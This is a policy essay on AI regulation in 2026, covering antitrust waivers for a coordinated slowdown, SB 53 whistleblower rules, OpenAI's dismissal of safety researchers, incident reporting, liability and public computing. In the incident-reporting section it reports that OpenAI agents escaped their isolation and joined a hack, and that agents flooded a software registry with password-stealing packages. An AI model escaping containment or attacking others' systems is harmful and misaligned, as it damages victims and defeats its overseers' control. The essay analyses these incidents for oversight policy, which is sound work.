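If a single federal agency enforces the law, a developer has to win over only that agency. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the agency will ignore a serious violation, and a 60 per cent chance that each of three states will. If they decide independently, the chance that all four ignore it is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.11

If four regulators decide independently, the chance that at least one acts rises from 50 to 89 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because the same lobbyists press all four and the company keeps the same information from each of them. Still, different parties often control the federal government and the states, so the political pressures differ. In Europe, French regulators fined Google and Facebook while Ireland's regulator was slow to act.

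Having more enforcers also makes a bad case more likely. If each of the four has a 5 per cent chance of bringing one, the chance of at least one is about 19 per cent. A company has to pay its lawyers even if it wins.

One set of rules with several enforcers would keep much of the benefit and have fewer drawbacks. The July bill would do this by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue developers for breaking its rules. But they couldn't make up for a weak federal rule. If the Under Secretary raised the bill's thresholds, no state could use it to sue the developers it no longer covered. If the federal rules were only a minimum, states could still cover those developers under their own laws, as long as those laws set their own thresholds.

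### What developers asked for in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate to slow the technology's advance and improve safety measures. He wrote that the US government should mediate "or at least enable" talks between the companies, and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals that day (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

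Altman soon said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

AI companies later sought more than a waiver for certain conversations. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The "moat" in the headline is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out.

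An American antitrust waiver would not protect the companies everywhere. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that they have nobody in Europe to ask for one. The EU's main treaty bans agreements between competitors that limit "technical development," with exceptions for those that benefit consumers.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required. They are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

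According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs allege a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. That reasoning would make it risky for any company to ask whether its plans are legal.

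The plaintiffs allege that the companies replaced competition with a private agreement. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

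The plaintiffs' hardest task is probably proving that there was an agreement. In a 2007 case against the regional Bell telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not alone show that they conspired. Four executives praising the same essay may be little more than similar behaviour, although Lehane's statement about several weeks of joint work is stronger evidence. The subscribers must also show that the agreement made their products worse, which is hard because nobody knows how good the products would otherwise have been.

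### Sharing warnings and agreeing to slow down

The waiver debate often lumps together two kinds of cooperation that the law treats very differently. If one developer discovers that a certain prompt gets around its safeguards and warns its competitors, all of their products become safer and none has to hold anything back. Courts would normally weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

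The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats, but it does not protect price-fixing or the exchange of plans for future competition. The June draft would have extended that law until 2035.

An agreement between AI companies to delay new models by six months, or not to train any above a certain size, directly limits what customers can buy. Safety is a weak legal defence for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Companies that agreed to slow AI development would have to make much the same argument, so they would probably need a change in the law.

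Some cooperation falls between the two. A common safety test does not limit output if each company decides for itself what to do with the result, but it does if the companies agree not to release any model that fails. The leading developers could then design a test that a rival releasing open weights could never pass.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance and thought developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber chose the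 experts, did not name them beside their answers and gave no count, so the answers don't show how common each view is in the profession.

The experts suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would sue over a proposed plan. This would work well for joint testing. But a letter would not stop subscribers or other private plaintiffs from suing, so guidance alone would not give the companies the protection they want.

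### Coordination or cartel?

The case for letting developers coordinate starts from the competitive pressure on each of them. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each slow down for safety or race ahead. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for them, with A's result first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several developers acknowledged this "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the danger is serious, competition is speeding up something that harms people who never bought the product. Antitrust law is then an obstacle to an agreement that would protect them, and Congress may take years to act.

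But the same table describes two petrol stations that would both profit from keeping prices high and are each tempted to undercut the other. The table leaves out everyone except the companies, so it can't be used to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. An outsider would have to find out whether the companies gain from a lower risk of disaster or from weaker competition.

It is difficult to find out whether an agreement to slow development would make anyone safer when only the companies know how dangerous their models are. Suppose four developers each spend $20 billion a year on training and agree to cut it by a quarter. Each saves $5 billion a year, and few customers leave, because none of the four offers anything much better. The agreement would be profitable even if it made nobody safer. It would also preserve the leaders' positions, but smaller competitors, including those abroad, would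 keep working, so the four would have a reason to ask the government to bind them too. This is the administration's complaint about moats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". The companies would save the same amount whether or not they were sincere, but the evidence doesn't show that they are insincere.

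There can therefore be strong reasons for a slowdown even when there is little reason to let the companies arrange it among themselves. Congress could order a slowdown that applied to every developer above a threshold, with published terms that courts could review. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not do this, because the government would have to show that a particular model posed an imminent danger.

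The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a middle course. Companies can get a defence against antitrust lawsuits by joining a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors to meet a threat to national defence. Officials run the meetings and keep transcripts, while the antitrust authorities monitor what the companies do. Federal officials used the act in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar agreement for AI would provide the government mediation Amodei asked for and leave a record for Congress to inspect.

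Official approval of an antitrust waiver would not be enough by itself. The federal commission that had to approve telephone mergers after 1921 allowed nearly all of them. A waiver for AI developers would also need an expiry date, so that they had to justify it again, and public minutes, so that smaller competitors and customers could challenge what the companies agreed.

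## Whistleblowers, lawsuits and public computing

The safeguards on an antitrust waiver would work only if officials chose to use them. Other rules give power to people who can act without waiting for an agency, such as employees who report dangers, customers who sue, and university researchers with computers of their own.

### What California protects

Before 2026, California's general whistleblower law protected only employees who reported that someone had broken the law, but many of the risks that worry AI safety researchers involve no lawbreaking. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, added protection for reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act. The new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing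 or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it depends on whom they tell.

| Who receives the report | Safety staff warning of a catastrophic danger | Any employee reporting a breach of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| A federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Protected | Protected |
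| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

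The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps. The law does not protect contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, or outside evaluators, so a developer could punish an evaluator for helping a government investigation. A risk of 49 deaths falls below the law's threshold, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers danger to a single person. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer the law counts as large, so the employee's own lawsuit is the main deterrent. The San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments removed many people from the protection and cut the largest fines from $10 million to $1 million.

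### OpenAI's dismissals

In September 2026, Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". OpenAI's president then signed a White House accord that commits developers to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, which President Trump called "morally binding". At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a case that also involved the evaluator METR. The dismissals came two days after the signing, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) by Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers and so are not neutral.

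OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that safety concerns were the reason for the firings but did not explain what the researchers had done.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety committees, warns that employees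 can no longer tell which conduct might get them dismissed.

All three probably count as safety staff under SB 53. But METR is a private non-profit, so the law would not protect what Korbak or Balesni told it, even if they had described a grave danger. The law would protect a warning to a manager that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework. If such a warning contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. Wang's email incident is the sort of independent reason an employer would give. A general argument with executives about industry policy might not count as a report of danger.

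OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason, since details of a hack can help the next attacker. But without a protected report, the researchers can't use SB 53 to make the company produce its evidence in court. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting reports to evaluators who already work under a confidentiality agreement with the developer. Developers might then hesitate to invite evaluators in, so the change would work best alongside a legal duty to admit them.

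A broader bill in Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The proposal would also bar companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. It protects reports to officials and within the company, so it probably still wouldn't protect Korbak's conversations with METR.

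### Reports that outsiders can use

Employees matter partly because few people see official reports. In California, developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't request them. The office will publish only an annual summary without company names, and the first is due by January 1, 2027.

Many serious incidents don't have to be reported. California's SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and three require physical harm or a catastrophe to have happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. In the Hugging Face hack, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents got past their isolation and about 700 joined the attack, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report.

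OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident fits such cases badly, because it covers serious harm to "property", which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but don't bind the courts. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal passwords.

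Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, because victims and outside investigators exposed some of the incidents. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outsiders found it.

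Published safety frameworks have given outsiders more grounds to challenge developers. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, and that its tests had not found this ability in the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. In September the group said that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

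A private group could make these accusations because SB 53 makes large developers publish their promises and keep them. But only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. If the Attorney General does nothing, the company still gets credit for having a framework and decides what it means. OpenAI's reply shows how freely a developer can interpret a promise that depends on an ability only the developer measures.

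SB 53 also lets developers limit what the state learns from them. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but they decide how much to assess, so those that investigate less have less to report.

After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A state executive order has also called for a wider definition of reportable incidents. LawAI recommends that developers report a model's escape or cyberattack whether or not it causes harm, and that the state have the power to demand records, examine the systems involved and publish its findings. Officials could then check a company's account of an incident. LawAI would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose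 models, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model mainly responsible for the hack passed the compute threshold.

### The case for ordinary law

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks lawmakers should rely less on special AI agencies and more on the laws that already govern everyone else. In her Capitol Forum article *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that developers are trying to escape ordinary law by requesting a dedicated regulator, an override of state laws and an antitrust exemption. She compares these requests to the legal immunity that Congress gave internet platforms in the 1990s for content their users post.

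Teachout's argument depends on deterrence. Companies that can be sued for the harm they cause take more care, and investors avoid products likely to bring ruinous lawsuits. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed, and the facts they revealed led to rules on seat belts and labels. She wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to sue, so that a company can't escape enforcement by capturing one federal agency. She accepts regulation, but wants new safety laws to add to existing ones.

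Teachout's claim about investors is the weakest part of the argument. Teachout notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission can stop a company from selling shares to the public if it hides serious risks, and expects investors to refuse to buy once they know about those risks. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned publicly for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and investors have kept funding both companies. Investors may think a catastrophe is unlikely, or that nobody could collect damages after one.

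Developers have already had to pay under ordinary law in cases with identifiable victims. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Copyright law sets a minimum payment for each work, so the authors did not have to prove how much money they lost on each copy. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, and the company agreed to settle the next year.

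The law is less certain when nobody inside the company intended the harm. American computer crime law lets victims of hacking sue, but it mainly covers people who break in intentionally. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a plausible case against developers whose agents hack others, and it wants Congress to extend the law to companies that recklessly cause such break-ins. This supports Teachout's preference for repairing old laws.

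### Liability bills in Washington and Brussels

Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue over defective designs or missing warnings. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish technical documentation. Like the FRONTIER Act, both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

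The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did.

Some of those ideas survive in the revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right.

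The directive covers death, injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so it doesn't help someone whom hiring software unfairly rejects. Member states also have to write it into national law, and people in a country that is late can't rely on it directly against a private company.

The directive protects small developers by exempting open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. When a larger manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product, the two can also agree in advance that the manufacturer won't pass on the cost of a claim. Injured people can still sue the manufacturer, so the public loses little.

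### What lawsuits can't do

Courts are slow, and most Vioxx patients had to wait for a settlement until three years after Merck withdrew the drug. A settlement also leaves no ruling that later victims can cite. Proving causation may be a bigger obstacle. If a terrorist made a weapon with help from AI, victims would have to find out which model had helped, and the developer would blame the terrorist. American courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement to identify who caused the harm. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken sue its main manufacturers for damages in proportion to market share, because nobody could tell whose pills each mother had used. That approach would be harder to apply to AI, since one model may be far more dangerous than another.

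The size of a catastrophe creates a further problem, because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by Δp. The harm would be H, victims would win their case with probability q, and the developer could pay at most A. Avoiding liability is then worth

S = Δp × q × min(H, A)

to the developer, while the precaution is worth Δp × H to everyone. If Δp is 1 per cent and H is $1 trillion, it is worth $10 billion to society. With q at 50 per cent, a developer able to pay $200 billion would gain only $1 billion from it, and one with $100 million would gain $500,000. Liability alone therefore gives every developer too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, and the smallest has the least.

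Ordinary claims, by contrast, hurt small developers most. A lawsuit over a $20 million injury is a minor expense for Google but could close a start-up. A large company can insure itself or set money aside, and it can watch how customers use its models. A developer that publishes weights can't see or stop misuse, so insurers would struggle to price its risk. Large developers may not be able to get insurance either. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several big American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

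Broad liability, like a licence, could therefore drive out open-weight competitors. Lawmakers could limit the damage by making developers liable only for failing to take specified precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. A small developer could avoid most of the legal risk by running such tests. Preventing catastrophes would still require inspections and emergency orders, because lawsuits start only after someone has been hurt.

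### Public computers

Outsiders also need the means to check companies' technical claims. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, ideally at the University of California, but does not fund it. The law creates a consortium to design the cluster, and that provision takes effect only once the legislature sets money aside. The consortium would then have to report to the legislature on costs, funding and management by January 1, 2027. New York went further in 2024 with Empire AI, which has more than $400 million in public and private money to build computing for a group of universities.

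In 2023 a federal task force recommended that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, on a National AI Research Resource that would lend computing power and data to researchers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, largely for AI data centres, which is more than 900 times the recommended annual amount. The National Science Foundation began a smaller pilot in 2024, and in 2025 it offered up to $35 million for a centre to run a longer-term version.

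Budgets of this size are too small to train models that compete with the leaders', but they could pay for a lot of testing. Suppose a university has 1,000 advanced chips that each perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take them about eight years. Producing a billion words of test answers from an existing trillion-parameter model takes roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, or about two hours on the same chips, perhaps a day allowing for inefficiency.

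Like unpaid evaluators, researchers with their own computers still need the developer's permission to test closed models. A public cluster would be a much stronger check on developers if a law also let accredited researchers test those models before release.

Public computing can still leave researchers dependent on large technology companies if those companies own the machines. The federal pilot relied partly on donations, including $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft and $30 million of computing and software from Nvidia. Researchers gained access they would not otherwise have had, but they also learned to work on the donors' systems and may become paying customers when the credits run out. Academics who depend on a company's gift may also hesitate to criticise it. SB 53 would avoid much of this by requiring CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted" platform with its own expert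 staff. The state would still have to buy chips, probably from Nvidia, but it would not rent computing from the cloud companies that back the leading developers.

### Who would defend these rules

Gorz wanted reforms to leave people with enough power to keep what they had won and ask for more. Of the rules discussed here, private lawsuits do this best, because lawyers earn a living from them. American injury lawyers usually take a share of what their clients win, so they have fought limits on lawsuits for decades. In Europe, noyb has used the right to complain with similar persistence, but without the profit. But lawyers paid from damages have little reason to pursue risks that haven't yet hurt anyone.

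Watchdog groups need a way to act on what they learn. Ahmed's *The Demand for Transparency as Non-Reformist Reform* describes a scheme that sent volunteers to watch New York's criminal courts. Officials got used to the watchers, and the volunteers grew tired when no campaign was using their observations, though the work did draw the volunteers into politics. The Midas Project's complaints could lose their effect in a similar way if the Attorney General never answers them. Such groups would have a reason to keep reading published frameworks if they could ask a court to enforce them and recover legal fees when they won.

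Hundreds of OpenAI staff signed a 2026 petition on pacing frontier development, according to Korbak and colleagues. Reuters reported in *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) that an Anthropic researcher's public warning in September prompted lawmakers to call for new rules. SB 53 protects neither the petition nor the warning, because it covers only individuals who report to officials or superiors, so developers could lawfully discourage the kind of speech that has influenced Congress most.

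Most people affected by AI have no role in these rules. The AI Now Institute advises campaigners to organise around harms people already feel, such as data centres' demands on water and electricity, and notes that local activism led to pauses on data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. These local groups have more members than any AI safety organisation, but they may care little whether a model can help build a weapon.

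SB 53 brings some of these people into CalCompute's consortium by reserving three of its 14 seats for labour organisations and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. But the law dissolves the consortium as soon as it delivers its report. Lawmakers could instead keep it as the cluster's governing board, with a say over who gets computing time and what they study.
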